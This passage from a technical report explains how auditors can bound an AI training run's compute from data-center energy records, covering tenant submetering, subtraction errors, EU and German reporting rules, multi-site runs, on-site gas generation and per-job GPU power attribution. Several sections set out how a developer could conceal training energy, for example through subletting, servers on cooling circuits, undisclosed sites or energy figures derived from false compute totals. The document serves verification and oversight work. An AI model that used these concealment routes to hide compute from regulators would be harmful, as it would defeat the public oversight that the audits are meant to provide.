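| Missed feed | The auditor leaves out one of the eight feeds | 35 GWh |
| Double counting | The auditor adds a 2 GWh row meter to the hall meters above it | 42 GWh |
| Tenant equipment on a landlord circuit | 1 MW of servers runs from a panel labeled as cooling | 37.8 GWh |
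| Subletting | The developer rents a tenth of its suite to another company | 40 GWh, of which 4 GWh is the other company's |

Reconciliation catches the first two errors, a missed feed and double counting. With a missed feed, the tenants' energy adds up to 75 GWh instead of 80 GWh, and the 5 GWh gap matches the energy of one feed. With double counting, it adds up to 82 GWh, more than the building's IT equipment used.

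Servers on a cooling panel would pass this check if the panel bypassed the UPS systems where the landlord measures IT energy. The tenants' total and the building's IT energy would both be 2.2 GWh too low, so they would still agree. The missing energy would be counted as cooling, raising the PUE from 1.25 to 1.28. That increase is too small to prove that servers are on the panel, since weather can also change cooling demand. To rule this out, an auditor has to inspect the panels or measure the circuits that supposedly supply cooling.

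Smaller versions of this fault can occur without intent to deceive. For example, a tenant may keep network equipment in the meet-me room, a shared space where tenants connect to each other and to telecom carriers, and that equipment may run on the landlord's power. This has little effect on a compute estimate.

No electrical check can reveal subletting, because the meters correctly record everything the suite used. The auditor needs the subleases and an inventory showing who controls each rack. It is more worrying if the developer rents servers from another tenant in the same building, because part of its training energy then appears in that tenant's reading and every total still balances.

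### Direct submetering and subtraction

Direct submetering measures a tenant's energy by adding up the readings from the tenant's own feeds. Subtraction starts with the building's IT energy and removes what everyone else used. This method may be the only option if the landlord never metered the tenant's feeds, but it can be far less accurate.

If a building used 50.0 GWh of IT energy and the other tenants used 45.0 GWh, subtraction leaves 5.0 GWh for the tenant being measured. If each reading could be off by 1%, the errors are up to 0.5 and 0.45 GWh. Independent errors combine as √(0.5² + 0.45²), or about 0.67 GWh, which is 13% of the tenant's 5.0 GWh. At worst, one reading is too high and the other too low, and the error reaches 0.95 GWh, or 19%. A direct submeter with a 1% error would be off by only 0.05 GWh.

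This difference could decide whether the upper bound on a training run's compute exceeds the European legal threshold. If the remaining 5.0 GWh all went to one run, the upper bound is the 0.85 × 10^25 FLOP calculated earlier, which is below the threshold. Adding the worst-case subtraction error raises the energy to 5.95 GWh and the upper bound to 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the threshold. With a direct submeter, the upper bound would be 0.86 × 10^25 FLOP.

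The size of the error depends on the tenant's share of the building:

| Tenant's share of IT energy | Error if independent | Error at worst |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 2.2% | 3% |
| 10% | 13% | 19% |
| 1% | 141% | 199% |

All rows assume a 1% error in each reading. The suite at the worked site uses half the IT energy, so subtraction would give 40 GWh with an error of 0.9 GWh if the two errors were independent, or 1.2 GWh at worst. That is good enough for most purposes, but subtraction is useless for a tenant with a few racks in a large building.

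The worst case is unlikely if the other tenants' total comes from many separate meters. Suppose the 45.0 GWh comes from nine meters of 5 GWh each, with independent 1% errors. Their combined error is 0.15 GWh, and the error in the remainder falls from 0.67 to 0.52 GWh. The building's meter causes nearly all of that error, so replacing it would help more than replacing the other nine. If every meter in the building reads 1% high for the same reason, most of the error cancels, and the remainder is also 1% high.

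Placing meters at different points in the power supply can cause a larger error than inaccurate meters. If the landlord measures the building's IT energy at the UPS but the other tenants' energy closer to the racks, subtracting their energy from the building total assigns all the losses in the wiring and transformers in between to the one tenant without a meter. A loss of 0.5 GWh, just 1% of the building's IT energy, would make a tenant that used 4.5 GWh appear to have used 5.0 GWh.

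Subtracting the neighbors' energy from the building's total has one advantage over direct submetering when the auditor doubts the operator. The remainder includes the tenant's undisclosed feeds, as long as the building's meter covers them, while direct submeters would miss them. Making the remainder too small would require understating the building's total or overstating the neighbors' energy, and neighbors who pay by the kilowatt-hour would object to being overcharged. The auditor should use direct submeters for the estimate and subtraction to check that no large feed is missing.

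The 1% figure corresponds to class 1 in IEC 62053, the international standard for electricity meters. A class 0.5S meter has half that error at normal loads. These limits apply only to the meter. Large circuits also need current transformers, which scale the current down to a level the meter can measure. The transformers add their own errors, which grow when the circuit is lightly loaded. Redundant feeds are prone to this because each usually runs below half its capacity. An auditor should therefore ask for the class and last calibration date of both the meter and the transformers.

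### What operators have to report

The European Commission's 2024 regulation requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kW of installed IT equipment to report every year. The operator measures total energy where the supply enters the site, IT energy at every UPS that serves IT equipment, and energy from backup generators separately. It must keep a record of its measurement points and devices for at least ten years. An auditor could use this record to identify the site's main meters long after a run ended, but the ten-year requirement does not cover the detailed readings. The regulation refers operators to the European standard EN 50600-4-2 for the measurement method and does not itself set a meter accuracy class.

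The regulation does not require energy figures for individual tenants. A colocation operator that needs information from its customers may collect it through an anonymous internal system. The Commission and the national government can see each site's figures but must keep them confidential, and the public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages. Each site's figures cover a full calendar year, which is too long a period to isolate a 90-day run.

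In a wholesale building with a single tenant, the site's IT energy is the tenant's IT energy. The Commission, which also enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, could already have a developer's annual IT energy figure for such a building. But the regulation does not provide for using these reports to check training compute.

The European Commission published a second regulation, the *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. It will give each reporting site a public label with grades for efficiency. According to the National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026), the best PUE grade requires 1.15 or less, and the worst applies above 1.9. The first labels are due by 15 August 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objects during a two-month scrutiny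 period, which was still running in early October.

The label will give auditors a public PUE to compare with the one an operator claims, though both figures will come from the operator. It will not show the site's total electricity use, and the site's other data will stay confidential, as InfoCom's *Η Κομισιόν ενέκρινε κανονισμό για ετικέτες βιωσιμότητας στα κέντρα δεδομένων* (2026) explains. The Commission is also consulting until 14 December 2026 on minimum performance standards, but Mondaq's *Data Centres* (2026) describes these as covering matters such as energy efficiency, water and waste heat.

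Germany's Energy Efficiency Act (*Gesetz zur Steigerung der Energieeffizienz und zur Änderung des Energiedienstleistungsgesetzes*, Bundesgesetzblatt, 2023) comes closer to tenant-level reporting. Section 15 governs the operator's duty to inform customers, which Bitkom's industry guide *Energieeffizienzgesetz für Rechenzentren* (2024) lists among the operator's reporting obligations. An industry submission in the Bundestag lobby register, *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2407050007*, asked lawmakers to clarify how the section treats energy from installations that several customers share. Any figure under section 15 goes to the customer, so an outside auditor would have to get it from the developer or the landlord.

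Germany also published its first public register of data centers in August 2026. It names only 319 of an estimated 1,000 sites required to report, and another 166 reported anonymously, according to *Wie die Bundesregierung die Regulierung von Rechenzentren aushöhlt*, a netzpolitik.org article. The register describes sites rather than tenants. A bill to cut the German rules back toward the EU minimum had its first reading on 24 September, according to the Bundestag's *Beschleunigte Umsetzung der Energieeffizienzrichtlinie beraten* (2026), and netzpolitik.org expects a final vote in November. Anyone planning to rely on section 15 should check whether it is still in force.

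The United States has no standard federal or state rules for reporting data-center energy, according to *We Can't Manage What We Can't Measure*, an article by the American policy group ARI. Utilities can see a facility's total load, but in most places nobody outside the companies can see how it is divided. The international ISO/IEC 30134 series defines PUE and similar measures for whole facilities, and Tanner and colleagues note that these do not separate AI computing from other uses. A working group at the engineering association IEEE is developing P7100, a standard for measuring the energy use of individual models and workloads.

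Tenant-level readings therefore normally stay with the landlord and the tenant. An auditor can get them only if the two companies agree or a regulator uses separate powers to demand them. The tenant's consent alone may not be enough. ENERGY STAR's *Select sustainable*, a US government guide, tells tenants they have to work with, and sometimes through, the building's owner to get solid information about their space.

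### Confidentiality between tenants

Checking one tenant's energy use by subtraction requires information about all the other tenants, who have not agreed to an audit and may be the developer's competitors. A detailed power trace could reveal when a rival started a large training run or added new machines. The landlord's contracts may also forbid sharing this data.

An auditor can check a 90-day total without seeing each neighbor's trace. An independent metering engineer could inspect the meters, add up the neighbors' readings under a confidentiality agreement and give the auditor only the sum. ARI proposes a similar arrangement for national statistics, in which a third party would anonymize sensitive data before publication. The auditor would still have to trust the engineer to notice an inflated reading or a developer's machines running under another tenant's name.

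Summing the other tenants' readings conceals each one only if there are several tenants in the sum. The Commission's database similarly publishes an average for a type or size of data center only if at least three sites report in that category. In a building with just two tenants, the sum is the other tenant's reading. Direct submetering doesn't solve this, because an auditor who has the building's IT energy can subtract the developer's reading to get the other tenant's. The landlord then has to get the other tenant's consent, or the auditor has to skip the reconciliation and rely on the diagram and an inspection to find missing feeds.

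## Locating a run within a hyperscale region or across several sites

With a colocation lease, an auditor can find out which rooms a developer occupied and which circuits supplied them. When a large cloud company trains a model in its own data centers, there is no lease, so the auditor first has to work out which buildings the run used.

### Why a cloud region is harder to read

Cloud companies group their data centers into regions, which can contain many buildings. Customers who rent machines usually choose a region rather than a building. Hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, own both the buildings and the machines and use many of the machines themselves. They therefore don't need bills that split the electricity among their researchers, their chatbot and their paying customers. They may still meter each hall for engineering purposes, but no outside tenant has a reason to dispute the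 readings.

The work inside a building can also change from week to week. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes a dedicated long-distance network that joins the company's Fairwater data centers and lets Microsoft dynamically allocate pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other AI work among them. An inventory of one building's chips therefore doesn't show what they were doing.

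Published energy figures are too coarse to isolate one training run's energy use, because companies typically total them by site, region or company over a full year. Official statistics in the United States are even coarser. Federal surveys of utility sales tend to sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transportation, according to the environmental news outlet Grist. A permitting bill in the Senate would direct the Energy Information Administration to measure data centers' electricity use explicitly.

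### From the run's dates to the buildings' meters

The auditor starts with the run's dates, the chip type and the number of chips, which give the reported chip-hours. The auditor then uses inventories, delivery records and network diagrams to identify the buildings that held those chips on those dates, and obtains meter data for the same buildings and dates. Finally, the auditor converts the chip-hours into energy and compares the result with the meter data.

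Suppose the declared run from the worked example had taken place in a cloud region with six buildings, each using 80 GWh of IT energy over the 90 days. The developer reports that 7,900 H100s ran throughout, which comes to 17.1 million chip-hours. At 1.05 kW per chip, the H100s would have used 17.9 GWh. This is less than the 80 GWh used by each building, so the report is physically possible if one building held enough H100s.

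This test detects over-reporting more easily than under-reporting. If the building had used only 12 GWh, the reported chip-hours could not all have been run there. But 80 GWh is also enough for a run more than four times the reported size. To show that the developer left chip-hours out, the auditor needs evidence of how much energy the building's other work used.

When an item is missing, the auditor has to replace it with something broader. The table shows the effect on the upper bound if all the IT energy that remains in question might have gone to the run:

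| Missing item | Substitute | Possible energy (GWh) | Upper bound (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Dates | The building's energy for the whole year | 324 | 5.5 × 10^26 |
| Chip type | A chip that performs twice as many operations per kWh as the H100 | 80 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Chip count | None, so there are no chip-hours to test | 80 | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| Building | The energy of all six buildings | 480 | 8.1 × 10^26 |
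| Meter data | The building's maximum power of 70 MW for all 90 days, divided by a PUE of 1.25 | 121 | 2.1 × 10^26 |

These effects multiply, so an auditor who knows neither the dates nor the building has to allow for 24 times as much energy as one who knows both, which raises the upper bound to 3.3 × 10^27 FLOP. Even with every item of information, the auditor has to divide the building's energy among its jobs to show that the run stayed below 10^26 FLOP.

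None of these totals gives a useful lower bound either. A region could use 480 GWh without any of it going to the declared run, so a lower bound requires evidence that the run itself used some minimum amount of energy.

### Runs spread over several sites

*Gemini* (2023), Google's report on its first Gemini models, says that the largest, Gemini Ultra, trained on TPUv4 chips in multiple data centers. Each large group of chips split the model among its machines, while different groups processed different data and synchronized over Google's network. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) says that Google also trained a later family of models across several data centers, using multiple groups of 8,960 TPUv5p chips.

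Microsoft has described a similar system over a much greater distance. Its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, and a fiber-optic network lets them operate as one system, according to GeekWire. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, general manager Alistair Speirs calls it "a network of sites supporting that one job." This describes the system's intended use and doesn't establish that a particular model trained at both sites.

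Groups of chips that must stay synchronized need fast connections, but newer training methods relax this requirement. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team, April 2026) describes a method in which separate groups of chips, called learners, each train their own copy of the model on different data. A central program collects parts of these copies at intervals, combines them and sends the result back. It waits for only a minimum number of learners, so training continues if one fails.

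*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes secondhand a test in which Decoupled DiLoCo trained a 12-billion-parameter model, small by frontier standards, across four US regions over connections of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The Decoupled DiLoCo team's results for clusters of up to 2.4 million chips came from simulated failures, while the physical experiments used thousands of chips. Still, an auditor can no longer rule out a second site just because its connection to the first is slow.

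The method also changes the evidence that a multi-site run leaves. When sites train in lockstep, a stall at one holds up the others, so their power readings should show pauses at the same moments. When a decoupled learner fails, the others keep working, which removes that clue. But each learner regularly sends the central program a count of its steps and the tokens it has processed. If the operator keeps these counts, an auditor could use them to see how many learners took part and how much each contributed. The auditor would still need to know where each learner was, and the operator could alter the records.

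### What one site's meter can prove

A run's total compute is the sum of the compute it performed at each site:

C = C₁ + C₂ + C₃ + …

If the auditor shows that the run performed at least L₁ operations at site 1, the total must also be at least L₁, because no site can contribute less than zero. To put an upper limit on the total, the auditor needs to add together upper bounds for every site the run used, so a limit of U₁ operations at site 1 is not enough by itself.

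At the worked site, the declared run's 18 GWh corresponds to between 1.8 and 3.05 × 10^25 FLOP. Suppose the run also used another 9 GWh on H100s at a site the developer didn't mention. The whole run then used 27 GWh and could have performed up to 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so the upper bound of 3.05 × 10^25 may be too low. The lower bound of 1.8 × 10^25 is still correct, as long as the 18 GWh belonged to the run and the chips achieved at least 30% utilization.

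Energy data from one site can therefore show that a run exceeded a legal threshold, but not that it stayed below one. At the worked site, the lower bound already puts the run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. To show that the run stayed below 10^26, the auditor would have to rule out that it used another 41 GWh elsewhere. Over 90 days, that is an average of 19 MW, enough for about 18,000 H100s.

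This figure determines how thorough the auditor's search has to be. A few forgotten racks would not change the conclusion, but 19 MW could easily fit inside one large data center or be divided among several. Grid planners might not notice it either. Interface's *From Chips to Grids* reports that the association of Europe's high-voltage grid operators models large digital loads when they exceed roughly 50 to 100 MW at a single connection point.

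Chip ownership may be easier to establish than chip location. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them, but identified the facilities housing only 15%. An auditor could use a company's total holdings to set an upper bound on a run's compute without knowing where the chips were. For example, 50,000 H100s running for 90 days at 50% utilization would perform 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP. The auditor would also have to count any chips the company rented.

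### Power that bypasses the utility meter

The utility's readings leave out any electricity generated on site, even when the auditor has found every site. Grist reports that as of June 2026, gas generators totalling about 2 GW powered four US data centers, including xAI's in Memphis. Developers have proposed another 143 GW of gas plants for data centers, according to the Environmental Integrity Project, a watchdog group. Only about two dozen of the 74 proposed plants have construction permits under the Clean Air Act, so many may never open.

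Leaving out a fairly small plant could change an auditor's conclusion. Suppose a 15 MW gas plant supplied part of the electricity for the site in the worked example throughout the 90 days. It would generate 32.4 GWh, and the utility meter would record 67.6 GWh instead of 100. An auditor using only the meter reading would calculate 54 GWh of IT energy and an upper bound of 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and might conclude that no run at the site could have reached 10^26 FLOP. The correct bound, from 80 GWh of IT energy, is 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

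If the operator will not share the generator's readings, the auditor can ask for the gas supplier's bills. To generate 32.4 GWh at 35% efficiency, the plant would burn gas containing 92.6 GWh of energy. An auditor who knew only that the efficiency was between 30% and 40% would estimate an output of 28 to 37 GWh and use 37 GWh as the upper bound.

Batteries affect the total much less, because they can only return energy they stored earlier. If a 100 MWh battery is full when the 90 days begin and empty when they end, it supplies 0.1 GWh that the utility meter did not record during that period, or 0.1% of the site's energy. If the battery charges from the grid during the audit period, the meter already recorded that energy, and adding the battery's output would count it twice.

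A battery can have a much larger effect on the shape of the power trace, which matters when an auditor tries to detect training from the trace's rhythm. Converge Digest reports that Microsoft uses on-site energy storage, supplementary workloads and GPU power limits to counter power swings at Fairwater. If the supplementary workloads do no useful training, they also add energy that an auditor could mistake for the run's.

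### Grid data from southeast England

UK Power Networks, which distributes electricity in London and the surrounding regions, publishes half-hourly data on individual data centers. It adds up the power each site draws through all its meters and divides the sum by the maximum the site has reserved. It removes the sites' names and describes each site only by its connection voltage and whether it is company-owned or colocation. The current data start on 1 January 2023, according to the Greater London Authority's *Data Centre Profiles*.

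An outsider cannot turn these percentages into energy without knowing how much power a site has reserved. The percentage can also change when consumption doesn't. If a data center draws a steady 20 MW and raises its reservation from 50 to 100 MW, its published utilization falls from 40% to 20%. (This is utilization of the grid connection and has nothing to do with how efficiently the chips perform arithmetic.)

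Computer Weekly's *Data dive* analyzed the records of 96 sites up to April 2026 and concluded that AI training was visible in them. According to the article, spikes from late 2024 "likely" show large training runs starting, and a series of peaks from November 2025 reflects initial training on new NVIDIA Blackwell chips.

The data alone cannot support that conclusion. Computer Weekly grouped the sites by voltage and had no records of the jobs running at any of them. Training's power draw rises and falls about once a second, so a half-hour reading averages over roughly 1,800 cycles. New machines, inference or a change in reserved capacity could also produce peaks and dips at this scale. Computer Weekly attributes other changes in the data to heatwaves, capacity increases and a rush to comply with a "use it or lose it" rule for grid connections.

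The unpublished readings behind the percentages would be much more useful because they show each site's actual consumption every half hour. An auditor with legal access could add up the energy used over a run's exact dates, but only for the whole site.

### Estimating energy from a building's capacity

Without meter readings, researchers can estimate a data center's energy from its size. Guidi, Dominici and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, studied 403 American sites operating between May 2024 and April 2025. The Harvard-led team obtained most sites' power capacity from a private data provider, checked the buildings against satellite images and used a statistical model to fill in six missing capacities. They then calculated:

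annual energy = power capacity × hours in the year × average share of capacity in use

The researchers didn't know the average share of capacity in use, so they tried four values from 48% to 70%. The total was 68 TWh at 48% and 99 TWh, or 46% more, at 70%. Their central estimate was 82 TWh, at 58%.

For the average site in the study, which had a capacity of 39.9 MW, the same method gives a wide range of 41 to 60 GWh over 90 days. A real site could fall outside that range, since the method's values describe a large group of sites. An auditor who needs a safe upper bound should assume full capacity throughout, which gives 86 GWh.

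Guidi told Connecticut Public's *Data center climate emissions are worse than previously thought, Harvard study finds* (2026) that the study provides "a floor estimate." In the preprint, however, Guidi and colleagues do not present the national total as a formal lower bound. Leaving out data centers makes the total too low, but assuming too high a share of capacity could make it too high.

The study also could not separate AI from general computing, let alone training from inference, because operators do not disclose the mix of work at each site. Its figures therefore do not attribute energy to any training run.

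Estimating energy use from the study's carbon emissions would be even less reliable. The preprint's central estimate was about 45 million metric tons of carbon dioxide. Brownstein reports in *New Research Reveals Electricity Consumption and Carbon Emissions Behind Hyperscale Data Centers* that the version published in November 2026 gave 25.7 million for the same range of energy use. An auditor who combined the published emissions with the preprint's emissions per kilowatt-hour would calculate 47 TWh instead of 82.

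### Energy disclosure under the EU AI Act

Annex XI of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to provide an energy figure, which need not come from a meter. The EU's code of practice for these models includes a *Model Documentation Form* with a field for training energy. A developer that doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from "information about computational resources used." *Energy and resource efficiency*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and *AI, Climate, and Transparency* (2024), an analysis of the law, describe the Act's rule in similar terms.

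An energy figure that the developer calculated from compute cannot independently check that compute. Suppose the declared run achieved 40% utilization and performed 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the developer reports 0.9 × 10^25. The developer then divides the false number by 1.36 × 10^18 FLOP per kWh and reports 6.6 GWh. An auditor who multiplies 6.6 GWh by the same factor will get the reported 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the run actually used 18 GWh.

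An energy estimate based on chip-hours has the same weakness, because it falls by half if the developer leaves out half the chip-hours. The auditor can still check whether the reported chip-hours and FLOP imply a plausible utilization, but the energy estimate adds nothing to that check.

The form includes some details that would help an auditor locate the run's energy. Developers have to give the training time in days and the hardware-days for each chip type, but only to one significant figure. The declared run's 711,000 H100-days could therefore be reported as 700,000, which could represent anything from 650,000 to 750,000 H100-days, or 16.4 to 18.9 GWh. The form does not cover which buildings held the chips.

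A developer that rents its machines may have even less to report. If it cannot estimate the energy because a cloud or hardware company has withheld critical information, it can enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks. The EU's AI Office and national authorities can see the energy entry only if the AI Office requests it.

Developers also have to describe how they measured or estimated the energy, so a regulator can find out whether they used a meter. Erben and colleagues proposed comparing reported compute with energy consumption, but this check is informative only if the energy was metered. If it was, the regulator should request the meter readings and find out which buildings and dates they cover.

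The European Commission may eventually set stricter rules for these figures. It consulted AI developers on measuring energy use until 15 May 2026, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). The responses will contribute to a measurement framework for the AI Act, according to Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement*. For compute checks, the most useful change would be to require developers to report metered energy wherever readings exist, and to mark estimates and report them separately.

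## Dividing a mixed cluster's energy among its jobs

A submeter on the developer's suite at the worked site would record 40 GWh, but it wouldn't show that the declared run used 18 GWh of that. To divide the suite's energy, the auditor needs to know which GPUs each job used and when. The developer should already have this information, because the software that assigns GPUs to jobs logs it.

### What the scheduler records

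That software is called a scheduler. A researcher submits a job and requests resources, such as 64 nodes for three days. The scheduler queues the job until enough nodes are free, then reserves specific GPUs and starts it. Slurm, a widely used scheduler, runs one control program for the whole cluster and a smaller program on every node, as *Dalek* (2025) describes for an experimental energy-saving cluster. The scheduler logs each job's requested resources, assigned nodes, and start and end times.

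A large training run usually takes whole nodes for weeks. A restart after a crash can create a new log entry, so one run may appear as many separate jobs, and the auditor has to collect all of them. Research jobs tend to be shorter and may need only one GPU.

Inference might bypass the job queue. *Collecting Infrastructure-Level Measures for Energy Analysis in Modern Computing Infrastructures* (Pasianotto, Cozzini and Tosato, 2026) describes a research data center in Trieste where users once ran their own copies of language models as queued jobs. The center now also runs a permanent service that answers everyone's requests on the same GPUs. An auditor checking compute doesn't need to divide that service's energy among its users, only to establish that its nodes were answering requests and not training.

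### Matching jobs to power readings

Pasianotto and colleagues recorded the power draw of about 70 nodes once a second for 28 days and published the readings with the Slurm job log. An auditor can match the two by node name and time. For each job, the auditor looks up the nodes it used, selects their power readings between the job's start and end times, and adds up the energy.

The match fails if the clocks disagree. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) combined Slurm logs and GPU power readings from a cluster at MIT. The GPU timestamps used US Eastern time and the scheduler used UTC, so they were five hours apart until the clocks changed in mid-March. As with the tenants' meters, a clock error hardly affects a 90-day total, but for a six-hour job, five of the six hours of readings would belong to whatever used the GPUs before or after it.

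Readings can also be missing. After the correction at MIT, the number of GPUs with power readings typically matched the number the scheduler had assigned, but the ratio of the first to the second was at least 0.86 in only 90% of minutes. If 14% of 16,000 working GPUs had no readings, the auditor would lack data on more than 2,200 GPUs. Some gaps last for a whole study. *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters* (2026), which measured GPUs that hold a loaded program but do almost nothing, left out some of its cluster's 880 GPUs because the monitoring tools were unreliable on them. To get an upper bound, the auditor can assume that a GPU without readings drew its maximum power.

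Pasianotto and colleagues warn that ordinary monitoring systems tolerate gaps and keep only averages of older readings. Averages are good enough for calculating total energy, but readings missing from a gap can't be recovered later. Keeping the full data is feasible. The Trieste system produced 366 GB a month after compression, and at the same rate per node, the developer's 2,500 nodes would produce about 13 TB a month. A regulator would have to require full data retention before the run starts.

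### The energy of one job

A job's energy is the energy of its own GPUs plus a share of whatever else each node used while the job was running:

job energy = sum over nodes of [energy of the job's GPUs + share × (node energy − energy of all the node's GPUs)]

The part in round brackets is the node's remaining energy, which covers everything in the node except the GPUs.

Suppose two jobs share a node for the same period, with four GPUs each. The node uses 6.0 kWh, of which job A's GPUs use 2.6 kWh and job B's use 1.4 kWh. The remaining 2.0 kWh can be shared in proportion to GPU energy or to the number of GPUs:

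| Rule for the remaining 2.0 kWh | Job A's share (kWh) | Job A's total (kWh) | Job B's total (kWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| By GPU energy | 1.3 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| By GPU count | 1.0 | 3.6 | 2.4 |

Job A's GPUs used 65% of the GPU energy, so the rule based on GPU energy assigns job A 65% of the remainder. The two totals for job A differ by 0.3 kWh, or about 8%. As with other shared energy, the choice of rule depends on what the figure is for.

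The choice of rule hardly matters for a large training run, because both rules assign a job all the energy of any node it has to itself. The declared run used about 990 nodes. If it had shared ten of them with other jobs, an 8% difference on those ten would change its total by less than 0.1%.

Leaving out the energy used outside the GPUs is a much bigger mistake. In the Llama training test at Brookhaven, the node drew 7.92 kW. Its eight H100s are rated for at most 700 W each, or 5.6 kW in total, so at least 29% of the power went elsewhere. The usual conversion factor is meant for node energy. If the declared run used 18 GWh, including 12 GWh in its GPUs, and the auditor applied the factor to only the 12 GWh, the upper bound would be 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3.05 × 10^25. A truthful developer could then appear to have reported more computation than the energy allowed.

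Using the whole node's reading can cause an even larger error in the other direction. Fischetti (2026), in *Minibatch persistency, eight years later*, tried to measure a small training job's energy with the node's built-in power sensor while other people's jobs were running on it. The sensor overstated the job's energy by a factor of about 11. Subtracting the node's idle power didn't fix this, because the reading still included the other jobs' power. In a test on another cluster, where the job had a node to itself, the node used 210.9 kJ and the job's GPU used 54.5 kJ. Seven idle GPUs, the processor and the fans accounted for the difference.

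### Job energy on the VISPA cluster

The physics cluster in Aachen mentioned earlier is called VISPA, and it shows how such a calculation works in daily use. Metered PDUs record the energy of 12 of its 13 worker nodes, and software sensors record the energy of the processors and GPUs. Eich and colleagues divide each node's energy into three parts:

- **GPU energy:** each job's share depends on how active its programs were on the GPU, checked up to ten times a second.
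- **Processor energy:** each job's share is its processor use divided by the processor use of all jobs on the node.
- **Overhead energy:** this is the node's total minus GPU and processor energy, and the jobs share it in proportion to their running times.

A job's energy is the sum of its three shares. If the example node's remaining 2.0 kWh consists of 0.6 kWh for the processors and 1.4 kWh of overhead, and job A accounts for a quarter of the processor use, job A gets 2.6 + 0.15 + 0.7 = 3.45 kWh. This is less than under either of the simpler rules, because job A relies on its GPUs and job B accounts for most of the processor use.

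To check the method, Eich and colleagues looked at jobs that had a node to themselves, since the energy calculated for such a job should match the node's total. Most results came close, but a few were far too low, mainly for the first job after a long idle period, because the measure of GPU activity misses short bursts of work. The formulas subtract the full GPU reading before calculating the overhead, so the missed energy isn't assigned to any job.

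Every error Eich and colleagues found was an underestimate, so they tell users to treat the figures as a lower bound. The figures also exclude the network, shared storage and login machines.

An auditor should be careful about relying on this lower bound because it comes from a pattern in jobs that ran alone. A job on a shared node could still be assigned too much of the processor or overhead energy. A training run with whole GPUs to itself avoids the problem with short bursts, because the auditor can use each GPU's full energy reading and ignore the activity measure.

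### GPUs shared by several jobs

Some jobs are too small to keep a GPU busy. HTCondor, the scheduler used by VISPA, assigns each GPU to at most one job by default, but operators can change this. Voigtländer, Giffels and colleagues (2025), in *Pinpoint resource allocation for GPU batch applications*, trained the same small neural network under several arrangements on a server with eight GPUs:

| Arrangement | Jobs per GPU | Energy per training job (kJ) |
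|---|---|---|
| One job per GPU | 1 | 59 |
| Jobs take turns on the GPU | 12 | 31 |
| Jobs run together through NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) | 12 | 14 |
| GPU split into isolated partitions (Multi-Instance GPU, or MIG) | 7 | 13 |

The energy used for the same training task differed by more than a factor of four, so an auditor can't assume that a kilowatt-hour on a shared GPU represents the same amount of arithmetic as one on a GPU running a single job.

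Sharing a GPU also makes its energy harder to divide among jobs. MPS combines several programs into one, so monitoring software attributes all the work to a single program, and Voigtländer and colleagues could only roughly estimate how much of the GPU each job used. MIG keeps a separate activity record for each partition, but the GPU still reports only its total power.

Vamja, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances*, divide a GPU's measured power among its partitions. They first allocate the idle power according to partition size. They then use a statistical model to predict how much power each partition's activity adds, and scale the predictions to match the measured total.

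Suppose a GPU with an idle power of 85 W has two active partitions, one with two slices of the chip and the other with three. Dividing the idle power in proportion to slices assigns them 34 W and 51 W. If the GPU draws 285 W in total, the jobs have added 200 W. The model might predict 120 W for the smaller partition and 160 W for the larger, a total of 280 W, which is 40% too much. Scaling the predictions to add up to 200 W reduces them to 86 W and 114 W. With the idle power included, the partitions' totals are 120 W and 165 W.

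In one test, Vamja and colleagues found an error of about 40% before scaling. Scaling corrects the total but may leave the split wrong. No existing sensor can measure the true split, so they checked whether one partition's estimate stayed the same when the load on its neighbor changed. The estimate shifted with a general-purpose model. It was much steadier with a model built from the activity of the specific jobs running, but that model takes more work and doesn't give results in real time.

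Another option is to measure each job alone on a full GPU, but the results may not add up to the shared total. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), running jobs together on a GPU split into seven partitions used an average of 63% of the energy needed to run them one after another, though a few programs used more energy when sharing. There is also no settled way to divide a GPU's overhead power among the jobs sharing it, and *The Model Parking Tax* (2026) leaves open whether MIG and MPS change the idle behavior it measured.

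An auditor checking a large training run can usually avoid the question, because large runs use whole GPUs. If the suite's partitioned GPUs used 0.5 GWh in total and the auditor couldn't rule out that some of it went to the declared run, adding all 0.5 GWh would raise the upper bound by less than 3%.

### Errors in GPU power sensors

NVIDIA's documentation says that its GPUs' power readings are accurate to within 5 W. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) compared GPUs' readings with those of an external meter and found that the error was usually proportional to the power drawn, at up to about 5%, or 35 W for a GPU drawing 700 W.

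Independent errors in GPU sensors largely cancel when the readings are added, as they do with electricity meters. If the declared run's 7,900 GPUs used 12 GWh, independent errors of 5% per sensor would change the total by less than 0.1%, but if every sensor read 5% low, the total would be 0.6 GWh too low. Yang and colleagues say that errors could average out over many GPUs but that this isn't guaranteed.

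The sensors also miss much of what happens between readings. On the A100, and on the H100 when it is set to report "instant" power, each reading covers only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. The H100's default setting reports the average over the past second. In short tests on an A100 whose load rose and fell every 100 milliseconds, the error in measured energy had a standard deviation of up to 30%. Over a run that lasts weeks, the sensor takes millions of readings at different points in the training cycle, so this error should mostly average out.

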